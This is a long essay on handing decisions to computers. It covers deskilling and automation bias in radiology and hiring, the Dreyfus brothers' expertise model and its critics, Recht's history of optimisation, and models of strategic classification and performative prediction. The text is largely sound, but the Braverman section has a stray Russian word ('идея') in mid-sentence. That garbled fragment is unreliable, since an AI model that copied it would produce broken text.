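# Delegating key decisions to computers: deskilling, and the reshaping of human practice to suit machines

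## What it means to hand a decision to a computer

Delegating a decision to a computer means letting its output determine a choice that a trained person would otherwise have made, such as whether to biopsy a shadow on a scan or interview a job applicant. Sometimes the institution removes the person altogether. Often it keeps a person who signs off but rarely departs from the computer's output, in which case the computer has in effect made the decision. The practice is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1980s companies were building "expert systems", programs that applied rules gathered from specialists, and the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were arguing that no set of rules could capture what an expert does.

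One worry in the debate is that a doctor or an accountant who stops making a kind of decision may lose the ability to make it, and that newcomers may never gain it. Another is that institutions may come to train and manage their staff around what a computer can process, and so leave out the parts of the work that it can't. Both raise the question of which decisions people should keep making even where a computer could make them.

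By 2026 the question had reached much ordinary professional work. Digital Skills & Jobs Platform's *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026), a brief on an EU-funded site, describes generative AI (systems that produce text, code and the like) as already present in everyday writing, coding, classifying and decision support. It cites an estimate by the International Labour Organization and the Polish institute NASK that the technology could transform one in four jobs worldwide to some degree. The estimate measures exposure to the technology, not how many people use it or have stopped deciding for themselves. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. People seldom worry about losing a skill to a tool that nobody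 around them uses, so the survey is also weak evidence that health-care workers are using AI.

### Three ways to read a scan

A hospital that buys a program for reading chest scans could use it in three ways. In the first, the radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images, forms a view of each scan before she consults the program, which marks the places that look suspicious. She can then revise her view, but the decision is hers, and this is usually called decision support. In the second, the computer decides by reading the scan and drafting the report, which the radiologist then looks over and signs. In the third, the program's report goes straight into the patient's file, so the computer decides alone. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, use a similar division into decision support, blended decision-making and complete automation.

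Laws often require human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, override or stop an automated decision. A radiologist who must sign a program's draft reports has that power, but she changes the outcome only when she disagrees with a draft, and improves it only when she is right to disagree. Suppose the program gets 50 scans in 1,000 wrong. If she signs every draft, 50 wrong reports go out, the same number as without her. If she rejects ten drafts and is right about eight of them, she removes eight errors and adds two, which leaves 44, so the hospital pays for a radiologist but gets results very close to those of the program alone.

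A competent doctor signs so many of the program's drafts mostly because the program is usually right. After several hundred good drafts, reading the next scan from scratch feels like wasted effort, and if the hospital has set her daily quota on the assumption that drafts make her faster, she won't have time to do it anyway. The draft also makes an independent reading harder, because she starts with a conclusion and looks for reasons to reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence, both when it reports a finding and when it reports nothing. When a scan has no marks on it, she is more likely to move on.

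There is some experimental support for this. In a 2024 study that Crowston and Bolici review, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI support of varying quality for evaluating job applications. Expert recruiters with the less accurate system were more likely to read the applications carefully, and they judged them more accurately than recruiters who had the better system and didn't read carefully. With the better system, the more experienced recruiters did worse than the less experienced ones. This is one experiment about hiring, and its results may not carry over to radiology. Still, the mechanism looks general. As a system improves, its users have less reason to check its output, but only checking would catch the errors that remain.

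The signer can also feel less answerable. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School researcher, interviewed people in newly computerised workplaces for her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. One told her that if he followed the computer's instructions, "the computer is responsible, not me", according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

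A radiologist who rarely disagrees with the program may still be deciding for herself. If the program is right 99 times in 100, a careful and independent reader will also agree with it about 99 times in 100. She will differ from a reader who approves every draft only on the scans the program gets wrong. The hospital can tell the two apart only by comparing signed reports with later diagnoses, or by planting drafts with known errors and seeing whether the radiologist catches them.

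### What there is to lose

Judgement is the capacity to see what matters in a particular case, make a decision and answer for it. It includes recognising when the usual standard should not apply. For example, a program might flag a dense patch near the top of a lung, which would usually call for a biopsy. The radiologist knows from the file that the patient had radiotherapy in that spot two years ago. She reads the patch as scarring and orders a second scan in three months instead, and she will have to explain herself if she is wrong.

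Deskilling is the loss, through disuse or reliance on a machine, of a skill a person once had. For example, a radiologist with twenty years' experience may miss tumours when the hospital's scan-reading program is down, though he would have caught them before the hospital bought it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which the person would have learned it. This happens to a trainee who has only ever seen scans with the suspicious places already marked. Mis-skilling is in one respect worse, because the trainee learns the machine's errors. If the program regularly misses a faint kind of fracture and she treats its verdicts as correct answers, she will become confident that such scans are normal and miss the fracture even when the program is switched off.

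This matters to a hospital in practice because these same people are its fallback when the machine fails or gets a case it cannot handle. Where a radiologist signs the program's drafts, she is supposed to be the fallback on every scan, and that arrangement makes sense only if she could have read the scan herself.

Detecting a loss of skill requires measuring how well a person does the task without the machine, because performance with the machine can rise while unassisted performance falls. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people can perform at a high level because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI" without developing the skills themselves. Experts who lose skills they already had can look much the same from outside. After endoscopists in Poland began using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths on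 the days without it than they had before.

Evidence that a job requires less skill is easily mistaken for evidence that workers have lost skill. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14%. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced agents gained very little. Crowston and Bolici interpret this as deskilling because a worker no longer needs as much skill to perform well. That is a fair description of the job. But the gains were measured while agents had the assistant, so they don't show whether anyone would have done worse once it was gone. Some agents may even have learned from it.

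Computer assistance can also improve one part of a task while making another worse. In a 2024 study by Kim and Kang, also in the review, 97 analysts wrote reports rating mutual funds, and half of them could see the output of a rating algorithm. The algorithm improved their recommendations in simple cases but made their written explanations worse. This was especially true of junior analysts, who struggled to fit the algorithm's results into their own thinking and wrote shorter, less coherent reports. A firm that scored only the recommendations would have recorded a success, but the explanations also matter if judgement includes answering for a decision.

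### Braverman and the degradation of work

The verb "deskill" began as factory talk. O'Toole (2017), in *Upskill Your Career*, a post to a mailing list of the American Dialect Society, notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* traces it to 1941 and then produces an earlier instance. In February 1938 the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Cyril Newall, remarked that it was possible to "de-skill" jobs in the manufacture of aircraft but not possible to "de-skill" inspection. (He was addressing a dinner of aircraft inspectors, so one should allow for politeness.)

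Braverman, a former coppersmith, is mostly responsible for the place of deskilling in social theory. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) starts from the observation that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. To get the most out of that time, the employer has to control how the work is done, which is hard when only the craftsman understands the job. So managers collect the knowledge themselves and break the craft into small tasks. This also lowers labor costs. Charles Babbage had pointed out in 1832 that an owner who divides the work can buy exactly the skill each step requires, instead of paying a workman skilled enough for the hardest step to do the easy ones too. Braverman argues that machinery carries the process further, because the more science goes into the work, the less the worker understands of it.

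Braverman argued that the rise in average skill, which everyone in 1974 seemed to accept, concealed polarisation, with engineers and managers gaining command over the work while most workers lost it. He also argued that mechanisation automatically raised the level of skill recorded in national statistics. In the 1930s a US census official, Alba Edwards, had sorted manual workers into craftsmen, machine operatives and labourers, and by convention operatives counted as "semiskilled" because they tended machines. A truck driver was therefore semiskilled and the driver of a team of horses unskilled, though it's hard to believe that driving a truck takes longer to learn. This is a very good argument against the census categories, but a weaker argument that skill fell, because a bad measure can't show whether skill rose or fell.

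John Bellamy Foster's introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book reports a long-standing complaint from critics that Braverman overstated deskilling and understated "reskilling". Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) replies that the critics have oversimplified his argument, and that he himself rejected the идея that work becomes steadily more menial as too simple. The defence is only partly convincing, because his last chapter claims that the skill of the mass of workers falls in an absolute sense and that they gain no new abilities adequate to make up for the loss.

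Braverman's subject also differs from the hospital's problem, although both are called deskilling. He was writing about jobs that managers redesigned so that lower-paid people could do them. The radiologist keeps her job and title, but her ability declines through disuse, even if nobody intended it.

### Zuboff's paper mill

Zuboff's book is the standard counter to the claim that automation deskills workers. Her sites included three paper mills, where operators who had judged the pulp by touch and smell now had to judge it from figures on a screen. In one case, as Crowston and Bolici summarise it, automation let operators control more than the single function each had handled before. Their jobs required more skill, and they began to take over some of the managers' work.

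Burton-Jones explains in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* that a computer system can automate a task, carrying it out in a person's place. It also records the process as it runs, producing information that people can study to understand the work better. Zuboff coined the word "informate" for this. Using the information takes what she called intellective skill, a mixture of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning, whereas the old skill had relied on workers' hands and sense of smell.

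The mill shows that a job can still require skill after machines are introduced, but not that people keep the skills the machines replace. The Christian Science Monitor reports that some of the workers Zuboff studied came to rely on the computer so completely that they couldn't recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it showed up on their screens. Whether their new skill was worth losing the old one depends on how often the screens are wrong.

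A more recent study in Crowston and Bolici's review found a similar pattern. Jia and colleagues (2024) followed 40 sales agents who dealt with 3,144 potential credit-card customers. For half of the agents, an AI system made the first call and screened out people with little interest. Those agents were more likely to make a sale, since they could spend their time on better prospects. But the best agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, which the researchers attributed to the best agents writing better sales scripts and answering questions outside their training. When a machine takes over the routine work, the harder work that remains rewards people who are already skilled, and they may have developed that skill by doing the routine work.

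Zuboff did not think the technology alone determined these outcomes. Computer systems made information about the work available to subordinates, and many managers, feeling their authority slip, restricted what workers could do with the information or used it to monitor them. Cost encouraged this too, because firms could often justify the new equipment only by the labour it replaced. According to Burton-Jones, the systems in the offices Zuboff studied captured clerical work in great detail and could have given clerks more to think about, but managers and designers chose to emphasise automation, and the clerks' tasks gained no intellectual content.

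## The argument that expert judgement cannot be reduced to rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, argued at length in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners reason explicitly from separate facts, and that people become experts by growing out of this. That gave them grounds to call the change in Zuboff's paper mills, from touch and smell to figures on a screen, a step backwards. About a decade later, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they used the same argument to warn that courts, hospitals and other institutions were driving expertise out.

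The Dreyfuses' opponents were the people who built expert systems, above all the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. He believed that specialists work from rules of thumb, so a programmer needs only to interview them and write the rules down. Some of the results were impressive. MYCIN, for instance, used a patient's blood test results to produce a diagnosis and an estimate of its reliability. But when Feigenbaum suggested a rule in an interview, the expert tended to agree with it, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge was then in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases", which is what the Dreyfuses thought it was.

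### From novice to expert

Hubert told Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, that the theory behind this began with a quarrel in the US Air Force. Jack Thorpe, an Air Force psychologist, objected to preparing pilots for emergencies by making them memorise rules, and he offered the brothers research money to think about the problem. Neither knew anything about planes, so they thought about cars and drivers, meaning to swap in planes and pilots when they handed the work over. Stuart asked himself what he had done when he learned to drive and to play chess, and the brothers came up with five stages of learning a skill.

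A novice follows rules about features that can be recognised without experience. A student driver shifts to second gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour, which works until he reaches a hill and the car stalls. An advanced beginner has driven enough to use cues that are hard to define. She can tell a drunken driver from an impatient one, and she shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing. A description of that sound could not replace hearing it a few times.

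As the driver gains experience, he notices too much and can't yet tell what matters. To become competent, he has to choose a plan and ignore whatever doesn't bear on it. When he leaves the freeway on a curved off-ramp, he considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in. He concludes that he is going too fast, then decides whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. Because he chose the plan, he feels responsible for the result. He is relieved if he gets round the curve and shaken if he starts to skid.

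A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels in the seat of her pants that she is going too fast, but she must still decide what to do about it. An expert eases his foot off the accelerator by the right amount without deciding to, perhaps while talking to a passenger. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) adds a sixth stage, mastery, for people who go on experimenting after they have become experts.

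The Dreyfuses stress the importance of feelings in becoming an expert. A driver who has nearly caused a crash while overtaking can respond by adopting a stricter rule about when to overtake, but he will then probably stay competent and timid. He has a better chance of becoming an expert if he lets the fright sink in without analysing it. Hubert cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, some of whom found their failures too painful to face, kept their distance from the work and never got past competence.

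This part of the theory applies to a radiologist who signs a program's drafts, because she makes fewer decisions of her own that she could regret. If the Dreyfuses are right, she could look at thousands of scans this way and learn little from them. The Dreyfuses offer no measurements of this effect.

### Calculation and deliberation

The Dreyfuses say that novices, advanced beginners and competent performers use "calculative rationality", applying explicit rules to separately stated facts. Experts mostly do without it, but they don't act on every impulse. When there is time, they use what the Dreyfuses call "deliberative rationality", stepping back to ask whether an intuition rests on the wrong view of the situation, without falling back on rules to replace it.

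The brothers once interviewed an Israeli fighter pilot who had needed to change his view of an opponent in a hurry. He had just shot down a very good pilot and assumed that the next one was good too. Nothing he tried worked, because the other pilot kept surprising him. Eventually he realised that he was fighting a beginner who was doing everything wrong, and shot him down immediately. This new view saved him, and he didn't reach it by computing anything. An expert with more time can look for such a change deliberately, for example by consulting a colleague who sees the case differently.

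### The argument step by step

The brothers' case against handing expertise to rules, and their warning about institutions, can be set out in five steps:

1. An expert acts on thousands of remembered kinds of situation, not on rules.
2. An expert who has to state rules will therefore recite the ones that beginners learn.
3. A program built from those rules will be competent at best.
4. Institutions prefer decisions for which someone can state explicit reasons.
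5. Institutions therefore come to favour people who calculate over people who judge, and expertise is lost.

Steps 4 and 5 do not depend on the claim about machines in step 3. An institution that demands reasons can drive out people who can't give them, even if it has no computers or its computers are better than any expert. This matters because the claim about machines has become harder to defend over time.

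The Dreyfuses illustrate the last two steps with a ballistics expert in court. He has seen thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them, and he has no doubt that this bullet came from this gun. If he said only that, the opposing lawyer would ridicule him and the jury would ignore him. So he talks about individual marks on the bullet and the barrel and connects them by principles, although he didn't reach his view that way and has no special skill at explaining it in those terms. The jury then judges him on the quality of his explanation. A second-rate examiner with a pointer and a chart can do as well or better, and lawyers will seek him out for the next trial. The brothers add that judges, who expect all this of witnesses, rarely explain why they chose one precedent over another.

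Hubert heard a similar complaint from doctors who treat leukaemia. Government agencies required them to give rules for their decisions, so the doctors supplied rules they hadn't used. The agencies then objected that the decisions didn't follow from the rules.

### Whether experts calculate

The brothers cite a chess experiment of Stuart's as evidence that an expert can do without calculation. He had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker player who was still of master strength, even though the sums were supposed to occupy his analytical mind completely.

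The test is clever, but it shows less than the Dreyfuses wanted. Kaplan was the stronger player to begin with. Their essay doesn't give the scores or his results against the same man without the adding, so readers can't tell how much the adding weakened his play. Nobody can calculate very far ahead in five seconds anyway. The result also fits Feigenbaum's view that practice "compiles" an expert's rules so that they run without attention, as when an adult ties a shoe.

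The Dreyfuses think recognition explains expert judgement better than rules do. They cite an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, much as a politician recognises thousands of faces. They guess that a driver can distinguish a similar number of traffic situations.

The psychologist Fernand Gobet thinks the Dreyfus brothers' whole account of expertise is wrong. In *The Future of Expertise* (2018), he accused them of ignoring a large body of evidence that experts search ahead and analyse. Much of this evidence goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players, some of them world class, to think aloud while they chose a move.

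Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (2018), they point out that the brothers had limited their claim that experts don't solve problems to times "when things are proceeding normally", and had written a whole section on deliberation. In that section, a chess master puts calculation "in the service of intuition" by following a line of moves to a future position, then judging it intuitively. Stuart had also argued in 1982 that chess is unusual because a future position is as complete and meaningful to the player as the present one. A doctor, by contrast, can't inspect her patient as he will be three weeks into a treatment.

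Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that at least one of De Groot's positions was normal, since several players noticed that it resembled positions or openings they knew, and that the players searched ahead in that one too. He also found the Dreyfus brothers inconsistent about abnormal situations. They had written that masters calculate, but also that an expert's deliberation doesn't require calculative problem solving and that conscious calculation reduces an expert to competence at best.

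Gobet is more convincing about chess. If calculation added as little as the Dreyfuses thought, it would be hard to see why serious tournaments give players hours to think. He holds, as he did earlier in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (Gobet, 2012), that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, which seems more plausible than either alone. But the rest of the Dreyfuses' argument needs only the weaker claim that experts can't put much of what they know into words. Gobet doesn't dispute this, and he quotes with approval De Groot's statement that most skills depend largely on methods nobody can explicitly describe.

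### What experts say when someone asks for their rules

An example from the Air Force supports the claim that experts recite beginners' rules. Instructors taught new pilots to scan their instruments in a certain order, but when psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors didn't follow that order at all and scanned differently in different situations. The instructors were teaching the rule they had learned, and believed they still followed it. The example shows how an honest expert could give a programmer the wrong rules, but Hubert recounted it in his interview without figures, and it concerns a single profession, so it can't establish a general law.

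Rules might still describe what the instructors did. The tracking device had recorded their eye movements, and a researcher could have looked for regularities in the recordings without asking the instructors anything.

The Dreyfuses inferred that programs would reach competence at best, and this was mostly true of the programs of the time. In 1947 Arthur Samuel, at IBM, decided to write a checkers program that would follow rules he collected from masters. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel claimed only that it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. The Dreyfuses also expected that by the end of the century researchers would give up on building intelligence out of rules, and this forecast was fairly accurate.

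Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, defends the Dreyfuses by arguing that chess is a special case. A chess game has clear rules and, for practical purposes, a finite number of continuations, so a machine can search the promising ones. Medicine and economics have no such structure. This distinction is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that a machine can beat every expert without having the expert's judgement. Recht draws the same lesson in *The Irrational Decision*, according to Kun's (2026) review of the book. Programs modelled on human players' expertise never became champions. The methods that worked were searching through trees of moves, having programs play against themselves, learning to estimate the value of a position, and using a great deal of computing power.

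The Dreyfuses' claim that programs are "at best competent" holds, if at all, only for programs whose rules came from experts. They sometimes wrote as if it held for any program made of rules and facts, but Deep Blue refutes that.

### Whether a jury should trust an expert who can't explain

The brothers admit that institutions have good cause to look for explicit reasons, because people who must decide something together need to be able to discuss it. Suppose an experienced doctor says it is time to turn off a patient's life support, and the family asks how she weighed his chances against the cost of the machine. If she answers that she has done this many times and just knows, she may be right, but Hubert conceded that such an answer makes one feel "rather creepy".

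He also believed that only experts can recognise experts. In a study he described, researchers showed people videos of paramedics giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Competent viewers picked out the competent paramedics as the experts, because those paramedics were following the rules. Only the expert viewers could identify the real experts. If that is generally true, a jury can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud by listening to their testimony.

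Hubert's solution was to rely on the witness's record. In his version of the story, the silent expert has been right about the last 20 bullets, so the jury should believe him over a rival with a chart. But a useful record would have to be much longer. An examiner who gets one bullet in ten wrong will still get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and one in ten is a terrible error rate for a murder trial.

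Someone would also have to know the true answers, and in real cases people usually don't. An examiner may testify about a thousand bullets and seldom learn whether he was right. According to the Dreyfuses' own theory, people become experts by living with the outcomes of their decisions. Such an examiner might therefore become very confident without gaining much expertise, and the jury would be right to want more evidence than his word.

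The Dreyfuses are more convincing when they say that a good explanation is poor evidence of skill. They also claim that institutions therefore end up with the wrong people, but their essay supports this only with the courtroom story and a few remarks about psychiatric hearings and medical proceedings. They don't count how many good witnesses lawyers pass over, and it would take evidence of that kind to show whether institutions really do change in this way.

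### What machine learning changes

A programmer who uses machine learning doesn't need to ask an expert for rules. She collects many examples, say scans paired with the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical connections inside a network until its outputs match the diagnoses. She can do this even though the radiologist can't explain how she reads a scan. A computer can also easily store the 50,000 types of chess position that no interviewer could get out of a master.

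Brey notes that Hubert Dreyfus regarded neural networks as compatible with his account of intelligence, since what a network knows lies in its trained connections and not in stated rules. But Dreyfus doubted that they would achieve much. To generalise from old cases to new ones, a network needs some way to determine which past experience is relevant. For example, a network trained only on examples of people eating apples indoors has to determine whether apples are also edible outdoors. In Brey's reconstruction, a network that generalised as well as a person would need millions of processors instead of hundreds, an artificial body and something like a childhood.

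Engineers have since built networks with many billions of adjustable connections, mostly without giving them bodies. By 2026 such systems match or beat experts on many tests. Although a test is usually better defined than the job, the claim that machines are "at best competent" no longer holds as a general limit. Even Rousse and Scapini, who defend the five-stage model, accept that generative AI now lets novices produce expert-level work without the usual training, and they worry that it will also remove the junior jobs in which people acquire judgement.

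Rousse and Scapini instead draw a new line, and think that people will guide, assess and take responsibility for a machine's work, using intuition and judgement in ways that no algorithm can automate. The history of the old line is a reason for caution about guiding and assessing, since a system that can learn to read scans from examples may learn to assess readings the same way. Taking responsibility is different. A doctor can lose a medical licence, but even a program that diagnosed perfectly could not, so better performance doesn't obviously bring a machine any closer to taking responsibility.

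Machine learning also changes what the ballistics story shows. Suppose a police laboratory trains a network on 100,000 bullets fired from known guns, and it is right 999 times in 1,000 on new test bullets, but nobody can explain how. Like the Dreyfuses' wise witness, the network has an excellent record and cannot give reasons. A court might refuse to hear from either. But if it admitted the network and still ignored the man, it would be objecting to his lack of a measured error rate rather than his lack of reasons. The laboratory can measure the network's error rate quite easily, whereas nobody has ever worked out the man's.

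The Dreyfuses' claim about institutions therefore still holds, but I would broaden it. Institutions favour what an outsider can check, and a score may meet that need as well as a reason does.

This version is in some ways worse for people who rely on judgement, because a witness who can learn to give reasons, even if they aren't his real ones, still can't sit 100,000 tests.

### Recht and the wartime origins of calculation

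The Dreyfuses traced the preference for calculation to Socrates, who asked the experts of Athens for their principles and, when they gave him examples instead, decided that they knew nothing. Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, places the important turn in the 1940s, when mathematicians set out to design computers that would act as ideal rational agents. According to the summary in The Living Library's *The Irrational Decision*, they defined rationality in a way that made every decision a statistical question of risk. Hedgecock's *Messy people vs authoritarian systems* lists the four methods that Recht thinks underlie this approach: optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction. Early work on optimisation grew out of resource planning during the Second World War, and governments later applied its methods to economic policy and the Apollo moon mission.

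A standard example is the search for the cheapest adequate diet. Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of n foods that a person eats in a year, and c₁ to cₙ their prices. The problem is to make the total cost

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

as small as possible, subject to a condition for each nutrient i,

aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≥ bᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the amount of the nutrient in one unit of food j and bᵢ is the amount a person needs. No x can be negative. Because every expression is a plain weighted sum, this is a "linear program", and the mathematician George Dantzig found a general method for solving such problems. Kun retells Recht's story of a team that worked through a diet problem by hand with Dantzig's method, which took 120 person-days and made a good case for buying computers.

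One such exercise, according to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, produced a diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans that would feed an average American for less than $40 a year. The arithmetic was correct, but nobody had specified that people want to enjoy their food, and the method could not reveal the omission. Someone could add a requirement for variety, but would first have to decide how much variety was worth paying for.

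Recht thinks these methods suit problems with a clear, measurable and stable objective, where the people concerned agree that a mathematical answer is good enough. Other problems call for values and a less formal kind of expertise. *The Irrational Decision* (Bultheel, 2026) describes how Recht compares psychologists who want checklists to protect people from their own biases with the school of Gary Klein, which studies how people decide in natural settings. The Dreyfuses' view is clearly closer to Klein's.

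Recht's history fits machine learning better than the story about Socrates does. When a programmer trains a network, she supplies a quantity to maximise or minimise, which is what the wartime mathematicians wanted. The trained network can't give the definition that Socrates asked for.

Kun largely agrees with Recht about the limits of these methods but thinks computers are incidental. Most of the failures Recht describes, such as rigid medical rules and policies based on flawed behavioural economics, could have happened with pencil and paper. Kun says that even one of the successes, the scheme that matches new American doctors to hospitals, ran for nearly 50 years before anyone used a computer for it, and relied on a hectic seven-hour day of phone calls.

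This is a fair complaint about a book subtitled *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*, but it supports the Dreyfuses' claim about institutions, which doesn't depend on computers. Brey gives the example of criminal sentencing. A good judge considers the circumstances of the crime and the background of the offender. A legislature may decide, without any computer being involved, that judges must instead work from a fixed list of verifiable facts, such as the type of crime and the offender's record. A merely competent expert system could then take over from the judges. It could do so because the legislature had already removed the part of the job that needed a judge, not because the program had become as good as one.

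## How institutions change to suit what computers can process

In the sentencing example, a legislature narrowed the judge's job before anyone had built a machine to do it. An institution that already uses a machine can end up in the same place gradually, without anybody deciding to narrow the work. Suppose a university selects its students by computer:

1. The university records what it can easily code about each applicant, such as school grades and the number of books in the family home.
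2. It fits a model to these records. Children from homes with many books have tended to do well at school, so the model gives weight to books.
3. It admits the applicants with the highest scores, which rewards whatever happens to be in the records.
4. Parents find this out and buy books.
5. Schools begin to advise families on their shelves, and the university trains its admissions staff to verify book counts where it once trained them to interview.

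Next year's applicants then supply the records for the next model, and the process starts again.

The example of the books comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which cites a finding that pupils' success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in their parents' household. In the paper's hypothetical example, parents fill an attic with unread books before the university decides. This covers the process up to step 4, and there is good evidence that people do change their behaviour in this way. Step 5 is closer to what the Dreyfuses feared, a lasting change in how institutions train and manage people, but there is much less evidence for it.

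### Moving to the pass mark

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player, the "Jury", publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, the "Contestant", sees the rule and may change her features before the Jury applies it, but changing them costs something. If her features are x, she picks new features x′ to make

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

as large as possible, where f(x′) is the value to her of the decision she gets with x′, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving there from x.

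Suppose the only feature is a score between 0 and 1, the pass mark is 0.6, passing is worth 1 and each unit of change costs 3. An applicant at 0.5 can reach the pass mark for 0.3 and gains 1, so she moves. An applicant at 0.2 would have to pay 1.2, so he stays where he is and fails. The break-even point is where 3 × (0.6 − x) = 1, which gives x ≈ 0.27. Everyone above that passes, whether or not they are better suited than before. (In the original paper the two outcomes are worth −1 and +1, so passing is worth 2 and people will pay more for it.)

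If applicants' scores are initially evenly spread and only those who start at 0.6 or above are suited, 40% of applicants deserve to pass but 73% do. Nearly half of the people the university admits are therefore unsuited. The university can't identify them afterwards, because everyone who raised their score now has exactly 0.6, as do a few people who started there.

The university can respond by raising the pass mark to 0.93. Then only people who started above 0.6 find it worthwhile to reach it, so the university admits the right applicants again. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules of this kind when the cost has a fairly simple form, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. They also proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

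But with the higher mark, suited applicants who start below it must pay for a place they used to get free. An applicant who starts just above 0.6 must spend almost the whole value of her place to get it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a rule harder to game also widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups pay. Suppose a unit of change costs poorer applicants 6 instead of 3. With the mark at 0.6, suited applicants pay nothing, rich or poor. With the mark at 0.93, moving more than about 0.17 would cost a poorer applicant more than the place is worth, so poorer applicants who start between 0.6 and 0.77 fail even though they are suited.

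Institutions often keep the rule secret instead. Hardt and colleagues think this is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. The law may also require disclosure.

The model assumes that applicants never become better suited by changing their score. That is true of unread books, but if the score came from an arithmetic test and applicants raised it by learning arithmetic, the university should welcome that. Whether adaptation does harm depends on whether people can improve the recorded feature without improving what it stands for. The model also assumes that people know the rule, but real applicants usually have to guess it.

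### Models that fit the people they have changed

An institution that notices its model going wrong will usually refit it to newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of this refitting when predictions influence the outcomes being predicted. Their opening example is a bank that thinks a borrower is risky and so charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

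Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 20% of the time at a high interest rate and 10% of the time at a low one. A bank that predicts 20% charges the high rate, sees 20% default, and gets the same prediction when it refits the model. If it had predicted 10% and charged the low rate, that prediction would also have been exactly right, and half as many borrowers would have defaulted. The bank can't learn this from its data, because it never lent to these people at the low rate.

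Perdomo and colleagues make the point precise. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. The model's "performative risk" is its average error on that population:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)],

where Z is a random case from D(θ) and ℓ measures the error on it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would fit D(θ), the population it has itself produced, any better. A bank that keeps refitting its model can at most arrive at a stable one, and a stable model need not be optimal.

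The original illustration uses a biased coin, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that uses a model to predict whether trainees will succeed. Suppose trainees with good test results would succeed 70% of the time if managers ignored the model. Managers instead give better work to trainees with high predictions, so each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to a trainee's chance of success. A model fitted to records from before managers used predictions gives these trainees a 70% chance, but 74% succeed. After the firm refits the model to the new results, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% succeed. With further refitting, the prediction and the success rate both settle at 75%.

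That model is stable, but it isn't optimal, meaning that it doesn't have the lowest possible prediction error. A model that predicted 83% would overstate these trainees' success rate, which would be only 77%, yet its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188). Its prediction would make the outcomes less uncertain, and that would reduce the error by more than the overstatement added. For trainees with poor results, the optimal model would understate the success rate and also lower it. They would succeed 30% of the time if managers ignored the model, 25% under the stable model and 23% under the optimal one. A firm that chooses its models by prediction error therefore has a reason to prefer one that makes its staff more predictable, even if weaker staff do worse as a result.

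This matters more when predictions strongly affect people. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles on a stable model close to the optimal one if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise, a stable model can be "drastically suboptimal", according to *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024).

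Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. He considers a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives prominence to those with high predictions. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality, f*, and partly on the prediction itself. If fₜ is the prediction in round t, the next one is

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ),

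where α is the strength of quality, β the strength of the prediction's influence, and δ a penalty that the site applies to large predictions. With β = 2 and no penalty, predictions roughly double every round and run away. With δ = 2 they settle down at αf*, and the site ranks its videos by quality even though its own predictions had a powerful effect on what people watched.

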